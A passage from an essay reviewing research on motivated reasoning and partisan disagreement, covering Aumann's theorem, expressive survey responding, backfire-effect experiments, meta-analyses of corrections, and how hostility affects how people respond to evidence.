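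Common priors are the weakest premise, as Cowen and Hanson accept. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs, but other theorists think any prior is as rational as any other. *Change My View?* (2026) sets Aumann's theorem beside one by Blackwell and Dubins, in which Bayesians with different priors come to make the same predictions if their priors aren't dogmatic and they see the same infinite sequence of evidence. People who argue about tax policy have seen different and limited evidence, so the theorem doesn't show that their predictions will converge.

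Since theorists can't agree on which priors are rational, Cowen and Hanson ask which ones people accept in others. They suspect that most disagreement comes from chance influences, such as how someone first heard about a subject, combined with each person's assumption that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticize this kind of self-favoring belief in others, so their disagreements are dishonest by their own standards. Academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with each other, which Cowen and Hanson take as evidence that the failure is deep-rooted.

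This last step doesn't establish motivated reasoning. People may overrate their own judgment because it flatters them, or because they can examine their own reasons in detail but hear only a summary of everyone else's. Even if flattery is the cause, their wish is to think well of themselves, and they would have defended the opposite view just as stubbornly if they had started with it. The academics may instead doubt that their colleagues meet the theorem's premises. The theorem implies that at least one premise fails whenever a disagreement lasts, but we can't infer from it how often a wish is responsible.

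### Why a bias is not a share

To say that wishes cause most of a disagreement, we would need to know what it would look like without them.

Suppose one party's supporters think a claim is 80% likely and another's think it is 20% likely. In Thaler's experiment, people's wishes changed their odds by a factor of about 1.2 per message. If that happened once to each group, they would otherwise have been at 77% and 23%, so wishes would explain 6 points of the 60-point gap. If it happened with eight separate reports, wishes alone could have moved both groups all the way from 50%. The experimental result is therefore compatible with wishes explaining a tenth of the gap or all of it, depending on how many times the effect was repeated.

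The shares of disagreement that different causes explain also need not add up to 100%. Suppose a voter trusts a slanted newspaper only because he wants to think well of his party, and the paper misleads him. He would not have made the error if he had lacked that wish or if the paper had not been slanted, so each cause explains all of it.

A proper measurement would have to start with people's sincere beliefs on issues that the researchers had not picked for being heated. It would have to change what people want without changing what they read, and then follow them for years. It would also need a rule for people like Little's newspaper reader, whose distrust may remain after his wish is gone.

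No study comes close to measuring how much lasting disagreement motives explain. Hubeny's random teams lasted only a few minutes, and Celniker and Ditto measured ratings of research instead of long-held opinions. Research therefore hasn't shown whether motives are the main cause of lasting disagreement or a minor one. Researchers can, however, look at other causes and see how much disagreement is left for motives to explain.

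### Answers that change when accuracy pays

Surveys overstate how much Democrats and Republicans disagree about political facts. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some respondents money for correct answers. The gap between the parties shrank, which suggests that some people had been answering to support their party instead of reporting what they thought.

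*Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, from Poliscidata, describes Matthew Graham's later reanalysis of 44 studies of this kind. On average, the two parties' answers differed by 19% of the answer scale. Payments and other ways of encouraging honest or careful answers reduced this gap to 14%, a cut of about a quarter. Graham found strong evidence of expressive answers on the economy, guns and immigration, but little on the COVID-19 pandemic.

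Results vary even within one topic. In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report that paying people for accuracy cut the partisan gap in inflation expectations by about 70% around the 2024 presidential election. But Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a study suggesting that partisans' different views of the economy after that election were sincere. Few people have a firm forecast of inflation, so many may give a number that suits their party until they have a reason to think harder.

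It is also unclear what the money changes. Graham imagines a Republican named Roy who is asked in 2024 how the economy is doing under a Democratic president. Roy may know that it is doing well and say otherwise. Or he may have no ready opinion and form one on the spot from his dislike of the president. An offer of money might then make him remember that his sister easily found a new job. The payment would stop a lie in the first case and some motivated reasoning in the second. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that gaps between partisans' answers are often not sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to tell what they are instead.

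*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) disputes even that. It finds the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous, and proposes that people use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. If Roy would lose money by saying that the economy is doing badly, he can drop that claim and find another reason to oppose the president. His answer would then be more accurate but would predict his vote no better.

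When people have an immediate reason to be accurate, about three quarters of the average gap remains. The remainder may come from honest differences in information and trust, and may also come from wishes that shaped people's beliefs years earlier, which a small payment during a survey can't undo.

### What people have seen

Critics of motivated reasoning, whose arguments Williams reviews, think that much of the remaining disagreement is honest. Supporters of different parties have different experiences, know different people and hear different news. They also change their minds when someone shows them good evidence against their side, which suggests that they had not seen it before. But motivated people can move toward the evidence too, as the well's owner did, so a change of mind is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Nobody has measured how much of the gap these differences in information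 explain.

*Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) examines how loyal voters respond to evidence they can hardly dispute. The evidence was a video about "Partygate", the British scandal over gatherings in government offices during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The video came out unexpectedly while a nationally representative survey was under way, so Onishi could study how answers changed after its release. Even supporters of the governing party became more critical of the government's handling of COVID-19, felt less favorable toward the party, and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Independents moved the same way. Supporters of the opposing party hardly changed, probably because they had expected little of the government and could not rate it much lower.

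Onishi argues that partisans are less likely to reason from loyalty when the evidence of severe misconduct is clear and there is no doubt which party is responsible. This result counts against the idea that loyal voters ignore everything that hurts their side. But it is weak evidence about how much lasting disagreement motives explain, because disputes with evidence this clear tend to end. Disputes usually last when the evidence is complicated or people can argue about who is to blame, and Kunda's theory predicts that wishes have the most influence in those cases.

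### Partisans as press secretaries

Williams asks which theory best explains everything we know about partisans, because he doesn't think a single experiment will settle the matter. In his own theory, people who identify with a party come to want to promote it, and they unconsciously reason like its press secretary. They gain socially from being able to defend their side. Being wrong about politics does them almost no harm, and they rarely get clear feedback.

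The theory explains why partisans believe some things they would hate to be true. They exaggerate the dangers that their party promises to fight, which is hard to explain if they believe whatever comforts them. It also explains why they accept strong evidence, since a press secretary who denied obvious facts would persuade nobody. During the Iraq war, a sample of Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many Americans had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction, but they then disagreed about whether that number was high and why no weapons had been found.

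A critic can explain much of this without a motive. Someone may honestly think both that a war is necessary and that a given number of deaths is low. Voters may rely on their party's politicians and media because people who share their values seem less likely to deceive them, and those sources then make claims that flatter the party.

Williams replies that the slant of partisan media is obvious and that people are normally careful about whom they believe, so we still need to explain why partisans trust such sources. This isn't very convincing, because slant is much easier to see in a source you disagree with, as the two readers of the bypass column showed. His better reply is that sports fans and rival ethnic groups show similar biases. It would be a strange coincidence if the same pattern had a completely different cause in partisans.

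Williams admits that his own theory fits badly with the finding that partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side's arguments, since a press secretary would want to study them. He limits his account mainly to people who follow politics closely, because many others have few stable political beliefs to explain. He also treats the dispute as a matter of degree. He makes a good case that motives contribute to partisan disagreement, but he doesn't estimate how much.

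### A few motivated people in a group

Even a small number of motivated reasoners might keep everyone else from agreeing. Cremin (2024) models this mathematically in *Too Much Information & The Death of Consensus*. In the model, people take turns deciding which of two answers is correct. Each has some private evidence and sees what certain earlier people chose. Some are Bayesians, and the rest want a particular answer to be true.

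The motivated people handle their private evidence correctly. But when others' choices point strongly to the answer they don't want, they ignore those choices and treat the question as 50-50 again. When the choices point only weakly to that answer, motivated people take them into account but start from a prior tilted toward the answer they want.

Suppose each person sees only the choice of the person just before them. If everyone is Bayesian and private evidence is occasionally very strong, people far down the line become almost certain to choose correctly. Any share of motivated people, however small, prevents this. If 10% of people are motivated and half of those dislike the true answer, about one person in 20 will ignore strong evidence from those before them, and the next person can't recover it.

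Observing more people helps the Bayesians, because it becomes less likely that everyone they see is of this kind. With three people the chance is only 1 in 8,000, but it never reaches zero, so the Bayesians can approach certainty only if the number of people they observe keeps growing. This result is weaker than "a few motivated people block learning" suggests, because a group could fail Cremin's test and still be right nearly every time.

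Unanimity is harder to reach. As people see more of each other's choices, they get stronger evidence for the truth, but those who dislike the truth become more likely to reject that evidence. They then rely on their private evidence, which sometimes misleads them. In a well-connected group with 10% motivated people, no more than about 5% of the group would hold out in this way. So a few motivated people can prevent unanimity, but they would have to be very common to split a country evenly.

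Cremin's result also depends on people accepting moderate evidence and rejecting strong evidence. Onishi's voters seem to have done the opposite. Cremin cites experiments in which people used their own evidence well and other people's badly. But he notes that earlier work on a wide range of other biases found that groups reach consensus, as long as people have a nearly correct idea of how common the biases are.

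### Experts who get little feedback

Experts know more than voters and have more reason to get the answer right, but they also stay divided on questions that nobody can check soon. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he moved into AI alignment, argues that motives have more influence on such questions. His example is the risk from advanced AI. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%, while Nate Soares put it above 90%. They defined the question somewhat differently, but not enough to explain the gap.

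Herd draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can trust their intuition when they work in a regular environment and get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players work under these conditions, but people who forecast the effects of AI don't. The forecasters' careers, friendships and reputations also depend on their views, and bias can enter at every step of their reasoning, from how they frame the question to which colleagues they trust.

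Herd very roughly estimates how these biases combine. For someone who selects evidence carefully but is attached to one way of framing the question, the biases multiply the odds by about 2.3, so a belief that should be at 50% would end up at about 70%. For a typical person, the factor is 6.6, which would raise the same belief to 87%.

These factors allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement bias explains. Suppose one expert is at 10% and another at 90%, with biases in opposite directions. Removing the careful person's bias would move them to about 20% and 80%, leaving most of their disagreement, whereas removing the typical person's bias would move them to 42% and 58%, eliminating most of it. The estimate depends almost entirely on which factor applies, and Herd says that several of the numbers behind the factors are guesses. The factors include confirmation bias from prior beliefs as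 well as from wishes, so motives alone would explain less.

Experts could disagree because they set up the problem differently, even if none of them wished for a particular answer. Carlsmith lists six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Soares lists conditions that must all hold for people to avoid one. Suppose someone thinks each item on a list of six is 60% likely, regardless of the earlier items. The chance of all six is about 5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 5% if the list contains steps to catastrophe and about 95% if it contains conditions for avoiding one. A wish might influence which list an expert starts with, but so might training or habit. Herd looked for experiments on this kind of framing and found none close enough to use.

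## What a counter-argument does to the person who hears it

People usually argue without knowing how much of their disagreement comes from what they want to be true. For an argument to do any good, the listener has to come across it and pay attention. She may then accept it, or she may think of objections and accept only part of it. Any change of mind has to last until the subject next matters, and in the meantime other people may be telling her the opposite.

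Researchers have worried most about the objections people think of when they hear a counter-argument. Someone who thinks hard about why an argument is wrong may find new reasons for her belief and so hold it more firmly. If this were common, arguing with people who have entrenched positions would usually make matters worse.

### The prophecy that failed

Guess and Coppock trace the idea to a 1944 study of American voters, which mentioned in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. It became famous through *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to the messages, a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers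 would rescue her followers.

Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had shunned recruits and publicity now wanted both. Festinger attributed this change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they know clashes with something they believe or have done. Martin's followers had given up too much for the prophecy to drop it easily, but they could ease the discomfort by persuading other people that it had been right.

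The story now looks largely false. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked it against newly unsealed archives (he is an independent scholar, not the philosopher discussed earlier). He found that the group had been seeking converts well before December. One leading follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had sent out two press releases about the flood and lost his job at a university health center after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

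Researchers who followed other groups through failed prophecies generally did not see what Festinger described. Kelly cites studies of a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction, and of Jehovah's Witnesses who recruited less after a predicted apocalypse did not come. Some scholars of religion still argue that most groups survive such failures. Kelly replies that the survivors are easier to find and study than the groups that fell apart.

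According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, not everyone thinks that his criticisms overturn the theory of cognitive dissonance. The criticisms could be right without overturning it, because the theory also rests on laboratory experiments, including some in which people who argue against their own opinion come to accept the other side. But the prophecy study is now very poor evidence that people believe more strongly after events prove them wrong. Even an accurate account would have described only one group, and a large share of its members were undercover researchers.

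### Two backfires in five experiments

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, looked for backfire in a more ordinary setting, a correction in a news story. In the fall of 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could leave the impression that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. For a randomly chosen group of the students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and no active program to make them. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

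In the spring of 2006, the researchers ran more experiments with 197 students. One article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen sharply after the first cuts and had not recovered by 2004. On both topics, conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe the claim than those who hadn't read it.

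| Claim | Readers | Agreed without the correction | Agreed with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | Conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | Everyone else | 22% | 13% |
| The tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| The tax cuts increased government revenue | Everyone else | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler thought that the conservatives had mentally argued against the correction and come up with extra reasons to believe the claim. They doubted that distrust of the media explained the result, since a reader who distrusts a newspaper should ignore its correction, not believe the claim more strongly. A reader who thinks a source is reliably wrong does have reason to believe the opposite of what it reports. But in the 2006 experiments, labeling the article as from the New York Times or Fox News made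 no detectable difference, although the researchers admit that students may have overlooked the label.

The other experiments did not produce a backfire. A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded moderates and conservatives but barely changed liberals' views. An experiment on a claim by the filmmaker Michael Moore about the war in Afghanistan produced no notable effects. When the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with a simpler article and question, the correction persuaded conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler suggest the result may have changed because the Bush administration had by then stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, because conservatives cared less about Iraq than they had the year before, or because the new wording left less room for argument.

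A simpler possibility is that the first result was partly luck. That experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the difference would have disappeared if four or five of them had answered differently.

The 2010 article claimed only that corrections sometimes fail and sometimes backfire. Many readers took it to mean that corrections generally do harm, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. Nyhan rejects both readings of his own work in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021).

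### Looking for backfire elsewhere

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for backfire on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues, where they would expect backfire if it were common, and found no correction that reliably triggered it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

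An earlier draft covered 36 of these issues and reported one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. Poynter (2016) noted that even this one depended on how the researchers worded the correction. According to Flynn and Li's summary in *The elusive backfire effect*, Wood and Porter's explanation is that arguing with a correction takes mental effort, which most people avoid. If so, the people most likely to harden their views are those who care enough to make the effort.

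A correction deals with a single fact, and people might resist evidence about a whole policy more strongly. Guess and Coppock tested this in three experiments. For each topic, they compared people who saw evidence for one side with people who saw neutral material, mixed evidence or nothing. They looked separately at those who were initially in favor and those who were initially against.

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people and took place soon after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. Supporters of gun control were swayed by opposing evidence even then, when the subject was raw and they might have been expected to harden their views. Among supporters who saw graphs suggesting that gun laws don't work, 85% favored stricter laws, compared with 93% of supporters who saw no graphs. Opponents barely responded to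 evidence in either direction.

One of the other two experiments showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage, and the other gave 683 people invented studies of the death penalty like those Lord and colleagues used. Among people who favored a high minimum wage, those who watched two videos against raising it named a figure about $1.70 an hour lower than those who watched one video on each side. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant.

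These results are averages, so a minority could have hardened their views while everyone else moved toward the evidence. Guess and Coppock checked for this by measuring the spread of opinions, which would widen if people moved in opposite directions. The evidence did not noticeably widen the spread on gun control or the death penalty. On the minimum wage, opinions were more spread out after some of the mixed videos than after neutral ones. A few people could have hardened their views, or some could just have moved further than others in the same direction.

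A researcher who looks for these few people can easily identify some by mistake. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rate them again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating, and another didn't. The first experiment had 388 participants and the second had 532.

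One of the claims was that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mostly made of meat. An American who has never heard of Marmite might rate the claim 4 one day and 7 three weeks later without having learned anything new. If he read a correction in between, it would seem to have backfired. Claims with less stable answers "backfired" more often. The researchers measured stability in the group that read no corrections, and its rank correlation with the backfire rate was −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second.

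The comparison group also showed that the raw count of backfires can be misleading. In the first experiment, about 13% of ratings rose by at least two points after a correction, but 24% rose that much without one, partly because people find a claim more believable once they have heard it before. The second experiment gave a similar result. Corrections were no more likely to backfire when people considered the claim important or had believed it strongly, although the theory predicts more backfires in both cases.

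In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single-question measures produced 81% of reported backfires but made up only half of the measures examined. Nyhan and Reifler had used one question per topic. Unstable answers make large chance differences more likely in either direction in a randomized experiment, especially in a group of 33, and surprising differences attract attention.

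These experiments suggest that corrections and short pieces of evidence rarely backfire. They don't rule out backfire among people whose identity is at stake or who feel under attack, because most participants answered a survey alone, with nobody watching to see whether they gave in.

### Both sides move

Even if people usually shift their views toward the evidence, they often seem not to. This is partly because opposed groups shift in the same direction by similar amounts, a pattern called parallel updating, so the gap between them stays about the same.

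Suppose a town's schools have banned phones. Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that the ban has improved grades, and Tom thinks there is a 20% chance. A study then finds no improvement. They agree that such a result is half as likely if the ban works as if it doesn't, so both halve their odds that the ban works. The table shows how their estimates change over this study and four more like it.

| Studies that found no improvement | Maya's belief that the ban works | Tom's belief that the ban works | Gap |
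|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 1 | 67% | 11% | 56 points |
| 2 | 50% | 6% | 44 points |
| 3 | 33% | 3% | 30 points |
| 5 | 11% | 1% | 10 points |

After reading one study, Maya has moved 13 points and Tom 9, but Maya still thinks the ban works and Tom still thinks it doesn't. Tom sees that Maya kept her view after reading a study against it, and he may conclude that she believes what she wants to believe. Maya knows that she has become less sure, and she sees that Tom is now even surer that she is wrong. Each could take the other for a dogmatist, though both changed their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

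The gap closes only if the evidence keeps favoring the same side. If the second study had been equally strong but had found an improvement, Maya and Tom would both have gone back to where they started. In a long public dispute with studies on each side, they could read and respond honestly for years without getting much closer.

Participants' answers in Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment show the same pattern. On a 7-point scale of belief that the death penalty reduces crime, supporters were at an estimated 4.4 or so and opponents at about 2.2 after two studies with evidence against deterrence. After two studies with evidence for it, supporters were at about 5.4 and opponents at about 3.2. Both groups were about one point higher after the evidence for deterrence, and the gap between them was about 2.2 points in either case.

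Opinions about the policy moved less than beliefs about the facts. The same change of evidence shifted support for the death penalty by about 0.7 points among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents. Nyhan describes similar results in other studies, where people accept a correction and then blame someone else for the facts or question the source. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could the reasons people have for their opinions. Someone who opposes the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people would have no need to change her mind if she learned that it deters murder.

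### How much corrections achieve on average

Experiments differ in topic, wording and participants, so researchers use meta-analyses to average the results of many studies. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies of misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.11, about a tenth of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

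Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this number mixes two quantities. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100. Fake evidence raises the rating to 60, and a correction lowers it to 40. The meta-analysis would count the 20 points the correction removed as positive and the 20 points of the increase that remained as negative. The two would average zero, although the correction undid half of the damage.

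*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) argues against averaging the effect of corrections with the false belief that remains. If a dieter wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, averaging the five he lost with the five he didn't would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Simmons analyzed the two quantities separately and found an average of 0.48 for the effect of corrections and −0.39 for the remaining false belief.

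Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined figure. By "debunking" they mean eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it, and zero on their scale means that as much of the misinformation persisted as the correction removed. They mainly wanted to learn which conditions make corrections work better, using every experiment, but only 28% of the experiments had measured both how much misinformation was removed and how much persisted. They add that each set of results looked distorted on its own, as if researchers had held back studies in which corrections failed, or studies in which false beliefs did not persist, while the combined results looked more balanced.

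This last argument is weak, because two sets of results biased in opposite directions can look balanced when combined. The combined average also depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run. Simmons points out that the average is above zero largely because the data include more measurements of correction than of persistence.

The two sides disagree less about what corrections do. Chan and Albarracín estimate the effect of a correction alone at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, which means that a typical person who has read a correction believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who haven't. They write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have understood the 2023 article. Of 52 later papers that cite it, Butler and colleagues count 18 that use it as evidence that corrections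 do little or nothing against scientific misinformation, while Chan and Albarracín count six.

Simmons goes further and advises against citing any of these averages, including his own. Studies of different claims, corrections and audiences don't estimate a single quantity, and some of them are badly designed. He is right that 0.39 and 0.48 can't predict how well any particular correction will work. But the averages at least show that the headline result came from the method of combining the studies, and they agree in direction with the large experiments on backfire.

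Belief in conspiracy theories is a harder test, since a believer can treat the correction as part of the plot. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 273 results from 56 samples, with 27,996 participants. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports that the average effect was 0.16, a small reduction in belief. Checking specific claims, down to dates and numbers, worked better than teaching general skepticism. Offering another explanation of the event also helped. Only a handful of experiments had tested AI chatbots.

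An earlier review of 25 studies, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), found that most attempts did not work. The two findings are compatible. The studies in that review had an average of 287 participants, and a study of that size comparing two equal groups will miss a true effect of 0.16 of a standard deviation about three times in four.

Stasielowicz also warns that some attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs seemed to strengthen them, and that a bad attempt can therefore be worse than none. His results varied widely, and some methods may well do harm. But he considers many of the studies too small and at high risk of bias, and small studies of an effect near zero will produce some apparent backfires by chance. Participants could often guess what the researchers hoped to find, which might make the average effect look larger than it is. Most studies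 measured belief only immediately after the attempt.

### Why false beliefs last

In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. Beliefs like this one made it seem plausible that corrections backfire, because they had survived so many. Nyhan argues that false beliefs persist because most people who hold them never see the correction, and those who do often return to their old belief.

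Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 presidential election, most Americans who used untrustworthy websites never opened any of the main fact-checking sites. Only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from one of these websites also read the fact-check. Suppose 1,000 people read and believe a false article. At that rate, 30 of them read the fact-check. If it persuades half of them and a third of those later relapse, 10 people have given up the belief for good. An experimenter who tested this fact-check would call it a success, even though a poll would find 99% of the article's readers still misinformed.

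The effect of a correction can fade, even when nearly everyone hears about it. For years a rumor circulated that Barack Obama had not been born in the United States and so could not legally be president. In April 2011 he released his full birth certificate from Hawaii. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen to its earlier level.

Forgetting alone does not seem to explain why the rumor about Obama persisted. Three weeks after seeing corrections, participants in Swire-Thompson's experiments still believed the false claims far less than people who had seen no correction did at the start. One difference is that nobody campaigns for the claim that Marmite contains meat, while Obama's critics kept repeating the rumor after he released the certificate. People who trusted those critics heard from them much more often than they heard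 about the certificate. Nyhan notes that corrections last for weeks in some studies and fade in others, and he thinks that a steady flow of messages from politicians and friendly media often overwhelms them.

Wishes may still contribute to this, since people may forget an unwelcome correction sooner or choose to listen to politicians who contradict it. But someone with no preference about what was true would also return to the false belief if she heard the correction once and the rumor every week from sources she trusted. Nyhan therefore puts less hope in better corrections than in discouraging political leaders from spreading false claims and from tying them to party loyalty.

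## When argument hardens a position

In most backfire experiments, nobody insulted the participants, asked them to reply or told them they were biased. Real arguments are often rougher and are usually about something at least one person cares about deeply.

### Attacks on what people care about most

Yamil Velez trained as a political psychologist at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge worked. In his essay *The Fairest Test*, he recalls that his later research on COVID-19 misinformation kept showing people moving toward the evidence, which felt like a betrayal of what he had learned at Stony Brook. He could imagine his teachers replying that people don't defend beliefs that hardly matter to them, so an experiment on such beliefs would not show them hardening.

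To answer this objection, Velez and Liu asked each participant in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024) to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments against that position. Someone who wanted universal healthcare, for example, might read that it would lead to long waits for non-urgent treatment. In the second experiment, 76% of participants had held their position for more than four years, and average certainty was 96 out of 100.

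Velez and Liu ran five experiments. In the first two, they compared people who read opposing or mixed arguments with people who read only supporting ones. In the other three, the comparison group read an unrelated text.

| Experiment | Participants | Opposing argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Two or four single sentences | No hardening; certainty fell slightly in one group |
| 2 | 1,137 | Two or four single sentences | No hardening; certainty fell by up to 0.18 points on a 9-point scale |
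| 3 | About 2,000 | A passionate but civil paragraph | Agreement with their own position fell by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale |
| 4 | 2,017 | A paragraph attacking what the person had said | Willingness to defend the position rose by 0.19 points, and willingness to bear costs for it by 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 in all | A civil paragraph | Willingness to defend fell by 0.22 points; no clear change in willingness to bear costs |
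| 5 | | An attacking paragraph | No clear change in willingness to defend; willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 points |

After the third experiment, Velez and Liu began asking what people would do for their position, such as defend it in a public interview or make some personal sacrifice. They changed the questions because people who have already chosen the highest answer on a scale can't show that their position has hardened. In the first experiment, 71% chose the highest answer before they read anything.

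The attacks were harsh, although a filter kept out slurs. One participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

Participants in the first experiment thought up objections, as the usual explanation of backfire requires. They disparaged about 25% of the arguments when all were unwelcome, compared with 9% when all were welcome. But their positions did not harden, so thinking up objections isn't enough to cause backfire. Velez and Liu suggest that people may instead match the tone of the argument, so that someone who receives contempt returns it, for example by holding their position more firmly.

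They conclude that only the vitriolic arguments polarized people, but the evidence for this is weak. Attacks made people more willing to defend their position in the fourth experiment but not in the fifth. Attacks also made people more willing to bear costs in both experiments, but in the fifth the civil paragraph produced a small rise too, of 0.09 points compared with 0.20 for the attack. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so the difference could be chance. The clearest contrast is that the civil paragraph made people less willing to defend their position and the attack did not. It is therefore fairly certain that insulting people loses a chance to persuade them with a civil argument, but less certain that it hardens their position.

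The third experiment also counts against the idea that well-informed people are the hardest to persuade. The civil paragraph moved the most politically knowledgeable third of participants 0.43 points more than the least knowledgeable third, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

An attack mainly makes people's confidence fit the evidence less well, since an insult gives nobody a reason to become more committed to the view it targets. Velez and Liu did not quite measure this, though, because a person may resolve to fight harder for free universities without becoming any surer that they would work. They asked their questions right after people read the paragraph and did not contact them again, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

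### Hostile surroundings

*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) tested how people who are already angry with the other side respond to a polite argument. In two experiments with a total of 6,020 participants, people read that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare, was either speeding up or slowing down the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans considered this question equally important.

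The first experiment, run in 2016 with 1,514 people, did nothing to provoke them. Democrats and Republicans mostly changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts, though they sometimes came closer together. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence but, contrary to Kunda's theory, didn't make them more partisan.

In the second experiment, with 4,506 people in 2018, Kim varied the hostility. Some participants first wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read either a civil article about the law or a version that added insults to the same facts. One insulting version called the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable". A comparison group read about the Greek debt crisis.

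Kim counted a setting as hostile if it included the partisan writing task, the insults or both. The table shows how far, in percentage points, people's attitudes to the law moved toward the evidence they read.

| Evidence | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Favored their own party's view | 4 | 7 |
| Went against their own party's view | 6 | 3 |

Even in hostile settings, people on average moved toward evidence against their own side, but only half as far as in calm ones. Evidence for their own side moved them further than it did in calm settings. Each person read only one article, but if the effects add up, someone who read one of each kind would end up 2 points further from their party's view in a calm setting and 4 points closer to it in a hostile one. In a hostile setting, balanced evidence could then drive the parties apart without any single article backfiring.

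Kim argues that the experiment isolates a motive, because random assignment made the groups alike in what they knew and valued. That argument is weaker for the insults. A writer who calls Republicans idiotic shows that he is a partisan, and a Republican who only wanted the truth could reasonably trust the writer's facts less.

The writing task avoids this problem, because people who had done different tasks read the same article. A civil article in favor of the law raised support by 6 points among Republicans who had just criticized their own party, but had no effect on those who had just criticized the Democrats. The second group may still have had the Democrats' faults in mind and treated them as evidence against the law, but this explanation is less likely because the task alone did not change people's opinions of the law.

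The second experiment also had no group that skipped the writing task. The people in the calm setting had all just criticized their own party, so they may have been unusually open to the other side. The first experiment had no such task and gave similar results, so the task probably doesn't fully explain the findings.

Hostility makes beliefs less accurate when the evidence people resist is sound. It also makes their confidence match the evidence less well. Kim simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to the articles. Participants' answers closely matched the simulation in calm settings but not in hostile ones.

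Kim questioned the people in the second experiment only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra disagreement lasted. In the first experiment, most of the persuasion had disappeared when Kim asked again about 80 days later, and the effects of welcome evidence had lasted no longer than those of unwelcome evidence. The effect of a single hostile article would probably fade too, but many people read hostile political material every day. Kim therefore thinks ordinary survey experiments may overstate how much evidence changes minds outside them. This concern applies to many of the experiments that failed to find general backfire.

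### Having to defend a side

When someone makes a claim we reject, we usually ask them to justify it. They then have to look for reasons on one side of the question, and the search can change what they believe.

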